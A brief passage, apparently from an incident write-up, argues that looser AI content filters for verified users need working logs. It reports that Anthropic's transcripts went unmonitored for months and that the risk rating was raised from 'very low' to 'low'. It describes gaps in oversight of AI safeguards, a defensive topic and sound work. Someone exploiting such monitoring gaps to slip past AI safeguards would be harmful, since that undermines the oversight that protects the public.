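Looser filters for verified users need working logs. A vetted laboratory can have a dishonest member or a stolen password, and once the filter is off, the logs may be the only way to notice misuse. In this case the raw transcripts survived, but Anthropic searched them only after months without monitoring. It later changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps it hasn't found.
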